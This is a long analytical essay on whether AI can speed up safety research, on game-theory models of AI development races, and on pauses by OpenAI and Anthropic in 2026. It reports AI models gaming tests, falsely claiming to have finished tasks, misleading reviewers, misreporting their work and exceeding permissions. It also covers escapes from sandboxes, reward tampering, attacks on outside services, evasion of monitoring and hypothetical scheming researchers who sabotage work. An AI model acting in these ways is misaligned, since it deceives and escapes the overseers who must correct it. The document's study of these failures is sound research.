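The labour that speeds up safety research can also speed up capabilities research. In the example with 10 years of safety research and 6 of capabilities research, doubling both speeds leaves 5 and 3, and safety still finishes second. Let a be the factor by which AI speeds up safety research and b the factor for capabilities. Safety arrives in time only if

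10/a ≤ 6/b

so a has to be at least 1.67 times b, whether AI makes research twice as fast or a hundred times.

Doubling the speed of both safety and capabilities research also halves the time left for everything that AI doesn't speed up. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law would have four years to spare if superintelligence were six years away, but only one if it were three years away.

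Carlsmith proposes combining automation with a short slowdown. But safety could finish first even without a slowdown if a were large enough compared with b. The two factors depend partly on how developers divide their chips and partly on how much of each kind of work AI can do.

Suppose safety research would take 10 years without AI's help and capabilities research 6, and that AI makes the work it can do ten times as fast. If AI can't speed up 2 years of the safety research and 3 years of the capabilities research, safety takes 2.8 years and capabilities 3.3, so safety finishes first. If it can't speed up 4 years of the safety research but only 1 year of the capabilities research, safety takes 4.6 years and capabilities 1.5. These figures are invented, but they show that the work AI can't speed up may decide which finishes first.

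Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments, and each attempt in Chen and colleagues' experiment needed only half an hour on one GPU. But Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures might appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Researchers would then need many long runs to observe them, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. AI may also learn to automate capabilities research before safety research, which would give capabilities a head start.

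### Checking the results

Researchers can usually tell whether a model has become more capable by running it on a benchmark. If they are wrong, they lose some time and money and try again. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader argued that capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating safety.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed version of this argument. Before anyone releases a powerful new model, someone has to estimate the chance that it is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. Researchers can't test this by giving the model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and examinations of the model's internals,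 and judge what the results imply together.

That last step is easy to get wrong. If five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 3,125. If all five fail in the same cases, it is 1 in 5. Bowkis and colleagues expect such overlaps to be more common when copies of one model do the research, since the copies have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

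They also expect mistakes to be harder to notice when an AI does the research. If developers train a model on human approval, it learns to avoid the errors that reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a scheming test, where the model under test can read it. An AI can make both kinds of mistake without having bad intentions.

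So far the errors are mostly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues report that on coding tasks with no honest solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. It doesn't take an expert to see that a claim to have finished an impossible task is false. A mistaken assumption in a thousand pages of competent safety research would be much harder to find.

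Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research is unusually hard to check, but he thinks much of it resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Automated researchers could do much of that work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. For example, experimenters could train an AI without access to recent results in string theory, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge such work unaided, can reach the same results with the AI's help. If they can, the method might also help people judge safety research they don't fully understand.

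This is a good plan for finding out whether the checking methods work, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will. String theorists already know the results the physicists would be trying to reproduce, whereas there may be no known answer to compare with a new argument that a superintelligence is safe. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, have no good way to handle evidence whose errors overlap.

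### A researcher that is itself misaligned

An AI that didn't want people to control its successors could sabotage the research or hide how capable it was. Carlsmith cites Leahy and colleagues, who say the strategy has its steps in the wrong order, because people need to solve alignment before they can safely use AI to solve it.

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that an AI doing safety research doesn't need the perfect values it would need if people planned to hand it control of the future. To be useful, it has to follow instructions and turn down any opportunities to seize power that it actually meets. He compares this to image-recognition software, which is reliable enough for everyday use even though it can be fooled by odd pictures that would never confuse a person. The comparison is less reassuring for an AI clever enough to seek out such unusual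 cases itself, and Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives.

Carlsmith would rather use systems that aren't scheming, or detect and remove the scheming first. Researchers could test an AI in a vast number of harmless situations and watch how each change in its training affects its behaviour. Nobody can study people this thoroughly. If this failed, developers might still try to get good research out of a schemer under close supervision, but he finds that option "quite scary".

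In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 became the method that Chen and colleagues reported for a failure.

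The low figure is encouraging, though it includes only detected cheating. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases, so it might have missed the same things they did. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Small risks would add up over several generations. If each AI had a 95% chance of judging its successor correctly, and the judgements were independent, the chance of ten correct judgements in a row would be about 60%. Such a chain therefore needs either very reliable checks or a way to recover from a mistake before it passes to the next generation.

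### Which safety work AI can take over

AI can most easily take over work whose results people can check quickly and with little effort. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* notes that much alignment research is ordinary software and machine-learning engineering, such as writing and debugging code.

| Work | How people can check it | Prospects for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure | Benchmarks and audits, including some the AI hasn't seen | Already works on small models, with early signs on larger ones |
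| Writing code and running experiments | Whether the code runs and others can repeat the result | Agents did all of it in both 2026 studies |
| Choosing a question and interpreting the evidence | Expert review and further experiments | Poor in the two projects that experts reviewed |
| Developing theories that nobody can yet test | Argument alone | Uncertain, because experts often disagree about what is good |
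| Deciding whether a new model is safe to release | Judgement of incomplete evidence | Risky to hand over, because a mistake may be irreversible |
| Agreeing on rules between states | Whether governments accept the rules and keep to them | AI can assist, but governments have to consent |

The tasks in the first two rows take up a large share of researchers' working hours, so automating them would be valuable even if automation went no further. Researchers would have more time for the harder judgements lower in the table. But they would also have far more results to judge, and the time this takes could limit how fast the whole field moves.

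Agreements between states depend on more than good research. Carlsmith suggests that AI could negotiate, find deals that benefit both sides and help design ways to verify that each side is keeping its promises. A government might still refuse a well-designed agreement because it distrusted the other side or expected to win the race. More copies of an AI negotiator would not change its decision unless they changed what it believed or wanted.

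## How competition penalises a developer that takes more care

A developer that takes extra care gives its rivals time to overtake it. If a less careful rival then builds the first powerful system, the developer's precautions protect nobody. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of this problem, first issued as a technical report in 2013. It shows how competition can leave every team less safe than it would like to be, and under which assumptions this happens.

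### A race between two teams

In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

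A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI first and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which is worth almost s − d. Overtaking is the better choice if

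s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of d/e, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.6 without being overtaken, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If it chooses 0.8 instead, the follower's payoff would be 0.4 for accepting defeat and almost 0.5 for overtaking. The follower therefore cuts its safety to just under 0.5 and wins, which raises the risk to slightly above 50%. The leader's extra care makes a disaster more likely because it lets a less careful team win.

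The table gives the risk of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Tied teams take no precautions, even if they mind losing only a little. A lead of 0.3 allows a team 30% of full safety when enmity is at its highest, and full safety when enmity is 0.3 or less. Nobody knows how to place a real company on this scale, so the percentages are not forecasts.

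### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is high, the most capable team usually wins the race, but if μ is low, a team can win by taking less care over safety.

They compared three cases. In the first, teams don't know anybody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε then improves its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that event its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

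s = μ/(en)

In the other two cases, each team knows only its own capability, or everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams (μ = 2, e = 1) | 5 teams (μ = 2, e = 1) | 2 teams (μ = 1, e = 0.5) | 5 teams (μ = 1, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

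Extra teams increase the risk in every row. When everyone knows everyone's capability, this is because the gap between the best two teams shrinks as more teams join. If μ is 2, the average gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

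Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut in safety would put it in front, but two teams that know they are almost level can each see that it would. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an information hazard, where true information does harm by spreading. However, the table also shows that at the lower level of enmity, teams that know only their own capability are in more danger than teams that know everyone's, so knowing more isn't always worse.

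### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

The danger in the two-team case comes largely from the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) call this assumption extreme in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft. The success of real projects also depends on luck and on which technical approach turns out to work.

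Suppose two teams are tied at a safety level of 0.8 and their enmity is 1. In the original model, a team that cuts its safety to 0.79 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so both keep cutting until they reach zero. Now suppose the same cut raises the chance only to 51%. At a safety level of s, the team gains 0.01 × s from the better odds and loses 0.01 × 0.5 from the extra danger, so it stops cutting when s reaches 0.5. If the cut raised its chance by only half a percentage point, both teams would take full precautions.

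Emery and colleagues found that the warning about teams knowing each other's positions holds only when a small lead decides the race. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. As luck becomes more important, the reduction in competition outweighs the increase, and it is often safer for everyone to know where everyone stands.

They also questioned the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a loser's AI is dangerous too, the race becomes riskier. Losers tend to be the teams that take less care, and each team has a reason to rely on others' precautions instead of taking its own.

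The teams in the 2013 model also choose their safety level once and never react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh analyse a game in which two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm goes above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk grows the further above it the firm goes. A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if neither firm can do better by changing course alone. Fudenberg and Koh found that if the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but keeping pace with safety research is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria. If the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

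Secrecy makes restraint harder in this game. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a large lead before its rival responds. The 2013 result differs because each team moves only once, so it can use information about its rivals to work out how much safety to give up. Here, a firm that can watch its rival can wait, because it will see if the rival speeds up. This is closer to the situation of AI companies, which release new models every few months.

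Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, which supports Bostrom's older advice. But Fudenberg and Koh also show that, when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities possibly could. Each firm may still race because it expects the other to.

A developer that takes more care can also lose time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies that go from automating machine-learning engineering to building an AI better than human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they all had to observe the same limit on the share of computing power they devote to capabilities research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. Each company races because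 arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, while its rivals bear part of the added danger. If only one adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for all three.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose that speed, which means these figures don't show that real companies would race this hard. In his model, if every company increased the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. This counts against relying on safety research alone, though it depends on his assumption that extra safety spending has steeply diminishing returns.

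### A longer lead and a shared prize

Bostrom proposed two remedies for racing when Martin Ford interviewed him for *Architects of Intelligence*. He wanted whoever develops the first superintelligence to have the option of pausing at the end for "six months, or maybe a couple of years". The developer could check its systems and add whatever safeguards it could think of before slowly raising the systems' abilities to a superhuman level. He also wanted a credible commitment to use the technology for the global good, so that competitors would expect to benefit greatly even if they lost.

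In the race model, a longer lead raises d and a promise to share lowers e. The leader can be completely safe if e is no larger than d, which means the loser must expect at least 1 − d of what the winner gets. A closer race therefore requires a more generous promise. The loser must expect at least 70% of the winner's payoff when the lead is 0.3, and at least 90% when it is 0.1.

The follower also has to believe the leader's promise. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.3 and promises enough to bring the follower's enmity down from 1 to 0.3, but the follower sees only a 50% chance that the leader will keep its word. The follower's average enmity is then 0.65, so the leader can maintain a safety level of about 0.46, and the risk of disaster is 54% instead of zero.

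Ford objected that an AI that could quickly improve itself would give the first developer an enormous advantage, and that people have a poor record of making sure international agreements are honoured. Bostrom answered that AI might be easier to share than most things countries fight over, because it could produce abundance. Abundance would let a country promise more to others, but it wouldn't make the promise more credible, since a country that had won such an advantage could keep the abundance for itself. The longer lead is also out of reach for now if, as Bostrom estimated in 2026, the leading companies are only a few months ahead.

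Armstrong and colleagues suggest other ways to change the numbers. Teams could reduce n by merging, or reduce e by building trust through joint projects. Researchers could also, in effect, raise μ by favouring technical approaches in which skimping on safety gains little.

Whether developers should publish their research is less clear. In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom guessed that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and not ahead at all if they shared everything. Openness would make it harder for a small group to keep all the benefits. But if a completed AI needed more safety work, or had to run more slowly to be safe, a developer with no lead would have no time to do the work or accept the slowdown. He recommended openness for the time being, along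 with preparations to stop sharing science and algorithms later until it was safe to continue.

Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about complete openness. If every company published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and all would slow to the pace set by a common rule. The two conclusions differ because in the 2013 model somebody still wins the prize when the teams are level, while Gan's ideal case has no prize for arriving first. He accepts that real companies publish late and keep some research private. Such partial openness could be worse than full openness or full secrecy, because it would shrink the leader's margin for safety without removing the incentive to win.

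### Whether there is a race to win

All of these models assume that finishing first brings a large prize. Scott Alexander questions this in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He notes that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has it. Karl Benz and Henry Ford made fortunes from cars, yet Toyota became just as important. If AI is an ordinary transformative technology, a country that comes second will soon have it too.

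Alexander argues that a country two years behind in AI still has AI, but a worse version. Similarly, when the United States invented the stealth bomber, its enemies still had planes that were only slightly worse. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't.

The exception is a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes insurmountable. Developers really are in a race then, but they have no chance to correct faults between versions, so the winner is unlikely to keep control of what it has built. Alexander complains that people contradict themselves when they dismiss the control problem because AI is just another technology, then refuse to slow down because losing the race would be a disaster.

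In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about governments. A country has reason to race if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. But that much power would also make losing control of the system more dangerous and give rivals a reason to go to war before anyone finished building it.

The argument is persuasive against anyone who holds both of the views Alexander describes, but it leaves out a middle case. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three. A company three months behind would be only about halfway when the leader finished. That lead could be a large advantage, but the leader would have had months rather than one night to find faults. Alexander was sceptical of very fast takeoffs because progress depends on scarce computing power, which is also a reason to expect a slower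 takeoff than the one in his overnight example.

His examples are also mostly about countries, and a company can be in a commercial race even if its country is not in a geopolitical one. Edison had a good reason to be first with electricity, even though it did not make Menlo Park the centre of an empire.

### A prize that harms the winner

Alexander doubts that there is a prize, while Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that anyone should want it. Grace compares developers who hurry to chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so their chess will not win them anything. The mistake matters because developers use the race to justify imposing risks on other people and giving up on coordination.

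A small game can represent her image of cities dragging wooden horses through their gates. Suppose a city loses 1 unit by hurrying. If only one city obtains a treasure, it takes 10 units from the other, and soldiers who get in destroy 10 units in each city they attack. The table shows the average result for the first city.

| What the horse contains | Rival waits: wait / hurry | Rival hurries: wait / hurry | Best choice |
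|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 0 / 9 | −10 / −1 | Hurry |
| A useful device worth only 0.5 to whoever has it first | 0 / −0.5 | −0.5 / −1 | Wait |
| 50% treasure, 50% soldiers who attack only a city that lets them in | 0 / −1 | −5 / −6 | Wait |
| 50% treasure, 50% soldiers who attack both cities | 0 / −1 | −10 / −6 | Do what the rival does |

The first row is a true race. The second is close to Alexander's view of ordinary technology, where the advantage is too small to be worth the effort of hurrying. The last two differ only in whom the soldiers attack. If they attack only a city that lets them in, the first city should wait whenever the chance of soldiers is above 45%, whatever its rival does. If they attack both cities, the game is the stag hunt from Grace's 2022 essay, and at these odds the city does best by copying its rival.

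An AI that escaped its makers' control would probably not stay within one country, so the last row is closer to the danger Bostrom describes. The Trojan horse shows vividly that winning can be harmful, but it makes the case for holding back alone look stronger than it is for AI, because a city could lock its gates and let its neighbour take the risk.

Grace's earlier image, in a 2023 article for TIME, fits a shared danger better. A crowd stands on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might, and he believes he can sprint more carefully than Bob. If the ice breaks, they all fall in. They would be safest if everybody walked, but one person's belief that Bob might sprint is enough to prevent that.

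### What developers believe the payoffs to be

The obvious reply to Grace is that developers act on what they believe is inside the horse. If they expect treasure, they will hurry, and what is actually inside won't affect their decision until it is too late. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* about their own model, in which two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. Unlike the 2013 model, theirs allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing.

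One model covers two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest. At the lower of its levels of uncertainty, both countries race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause, even if they expect the other to race. Between these values, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.

Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work, but their formulas can be applied to that case. Suppose one country thinks a catastrophe would be 10 times as bad as winning is good, while the other thinks the two are about equal. The first country pauses and the second races. Pausing cuts the careful country's chance of winning from 50% to about 18%, but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%.

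They think perceptions are moving towards caution, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. Those developments show that officials have heard the warnings, but not how they would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a country sees coming second as infinitely bad and gives up its safeguards to go faster.

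Fear of losing should matter less than these warnings suggest, at least at the beginning. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calculates when two sides could both hold back without either wanting to break the agreement. As in Grace's stag hunt, the worse doom is compared with winning, the smaller the chance of doom needed to make holding back worthwhile. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% chance is enough. The calculation leaves out how bad losing would be, because nobody loses while both sides hold back. That becomes important once one side expects the other to race. The fear is therefore most harmful when combined with distrust, which inspections could reduce even if neither side changed its mind about how bad losing would be.

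Racing can create that distrust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. Bostrom told Ford that drawing governments in too early, with talk of a big arms race, could sideline people who favoured caution and cooperation.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave when they know the payoffs. In the experiment, 338 people played a simple race in pairs. Each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each Unsafe choice increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after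 which each round had a 20% chance of ending it.

Players were not significantly more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, though the researchers had expected them to be. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. They were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and there were signs that falling behind had a similar effect. These patterns come from an exploratory analysis the researchers ran after their original predictions failed, and the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions. Unlike an AI disaster, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that telling developers the true risk would be enough to make them careful if they could see a rival pulling ahead.

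People with accurate beliefs about the danger might also race because they have personal reasons to do so. Grace points out in TIME that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. A reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* added that, for an individual decision-maker, getting superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Such a person could agree with Grace about the danger to society and still want to build it.

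## What companies and governments did when slowing was tried in 2026

In 2026 the leading developers faced the choice that the race models describe. Several times, a company stopped work it had planned while its rivals carried on.

These events have different implications for three claims about slowing capabilities. The first is that a single company can halt part of its work for a few weeks. The second is that several companies can slow down together, so that none loses its place. The third and most ambitious is that companies and governments can slow the whole frontier, meaning every developer able to train the most capable models, in China as well as the United States. A brief halt by one company could be easy even if slowing the whole frontier is impossible. Bostrom's doubts apply most directly to the third claim.

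### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The year began with evidence in Bostrom's favour. Since 2023 Anthropic had followed a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules listing the precautions it would take at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those precautions in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which dropped that commitment. The company now relies on safety roadmaps, risk reports and external review.

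Anthropic blamed competition, which matches the reasoning of the 2013 race model. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned a lack of effective regulation.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

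Anthropic halted some of its training within six months of giving up its promise to pause, so a company can still pause without such a promise. But rivals have less reason to expect restraint from a company that decides case by case than from one that has pledged it in advance, and that expectation matters in a stag hunt like Grace's.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down over the summer. In July, agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face and, Fortune (2026) reported, four other services. In early August, the company found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. Astra was not involved in the July attack.

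According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately responded to the attack by halting research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked the other runs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

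Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. On 1 September, less than four weeks after slowing Astra down, OpenAI confirmed that the model was at the critical level and said it would soon be released with tighter limits on its hacking abilities.

Even so, OpenAI wrote that the halt brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", while both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities.

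Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including the head of safety systems. Bostrom's 1998 list of motives for pressing ahead includes profit and curiosity, but researchers who are curious about AI may still refuse to work for a company they consider reckless. If enough of them refuse, competition for staff gives a company a reason to be careful.

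OpenAI also reported that its models behaved much better. It built a test based on the July attack that gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks, which they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. With its safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for Astra's better behaviour, so the two-week pause probably explains little of it.

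### Anthropic's response

Anthropic at first appeared not to be slowing down. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging but added that "neither is stopping".

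At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revealed that the company had also paused some work. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents disclosed on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly halted its own tests. It also paused reinforcement learning in its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. (An environment is a simulated workplace with tasks for the model and a way of scoring them.) Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

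The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, but each company was responding mainly to its own incidents. Anthropic's other work continued, and it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, at about the time it disclosed the pause. Companies usually finish training a model some time before releasing it, so a pause in training may not affect their products until months later.

Anthropic had reason to look for the problem in its training environments. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating, or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Cheating in training is therefore a plausible cause of such behaviour, though Anthropic says it isn't the only one. This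 also means that a company can do useful safety work in a few weeks by finding and removing faulty environments.

The company had already slowed parts of its work before the July disclosures. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of cheating. By spring it was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and in some runs it had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which might teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer.

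### OpenAI pauses again in September

OpenAI's August repairs did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would never resume training the model that had escaped.

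The incident also tested OpenAI's new monitoring. In August the company had said that staff should pause an activity if they received an alert of the most serious kind and could not rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. In September the run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The monitoring did detect the problem, but the response was slow even with these rules in place.

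Two days after OpenAI announced the pause, Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) quoted Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asking whether OpenAI would patch the problem and resume as quickly as possible or find its root cause. OpenAI did something in between. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the previously unknown software flaws they found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

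This was a thorough search for ways out. But OpenAI may not have learned why the model had looked for one, since the company said its training had already penalised the behaviour correctly. Abandoning the model removed the risk from that model, but another trained in a similar way might do the same.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, several days after it began, and reported on 23 October that it had ended three weeks earlier. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. A competitor that relied on OpenAI's announcements could have thought the pause lasted much longer than it did. Such a mistake might do no harm when each company acts alone, but companies that had agreed to slow down together would need to know much sooner if one of them had started again.

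METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

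### The model OpenAI decided not to release

While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond what it had permission to do. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, drew on a New York Times report that gave the same reason.

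OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a commercially awkward time. Its annual developer conference was about to begin, and Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. The company therefore gave up a product for the time being but kept most of the capability gains behind it.

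OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is stronger evidence of restraint than the pauses are, because the tests found the problem before any customer had used it. But the decision may also have made business sense. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or does things they haven't authorised, and OpenAI was already facing legal action over its earlier releases. The decision shows that a company will hold back a model that is both unsafe and unattractive to customers. It doesn't show whether a company would do the same with a model that customers want but safety researchers distrust, which would be harder.

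### Repairs after failures

All of this can be read as maintenance. A factory that stops its production line to replace a broken guard hasn't decided to make fewer goods. If the companies stopped only to fix particular faults, the pauses are weak evidence of whether they would hold back capabilities until safety research caught up. The conditions for resuming work are a useful clue to why they stopped.

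| Halt | How long it lasted | What the company required before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training of its latest models for release | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, with more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Better monitoring and, for some environments, manual review |
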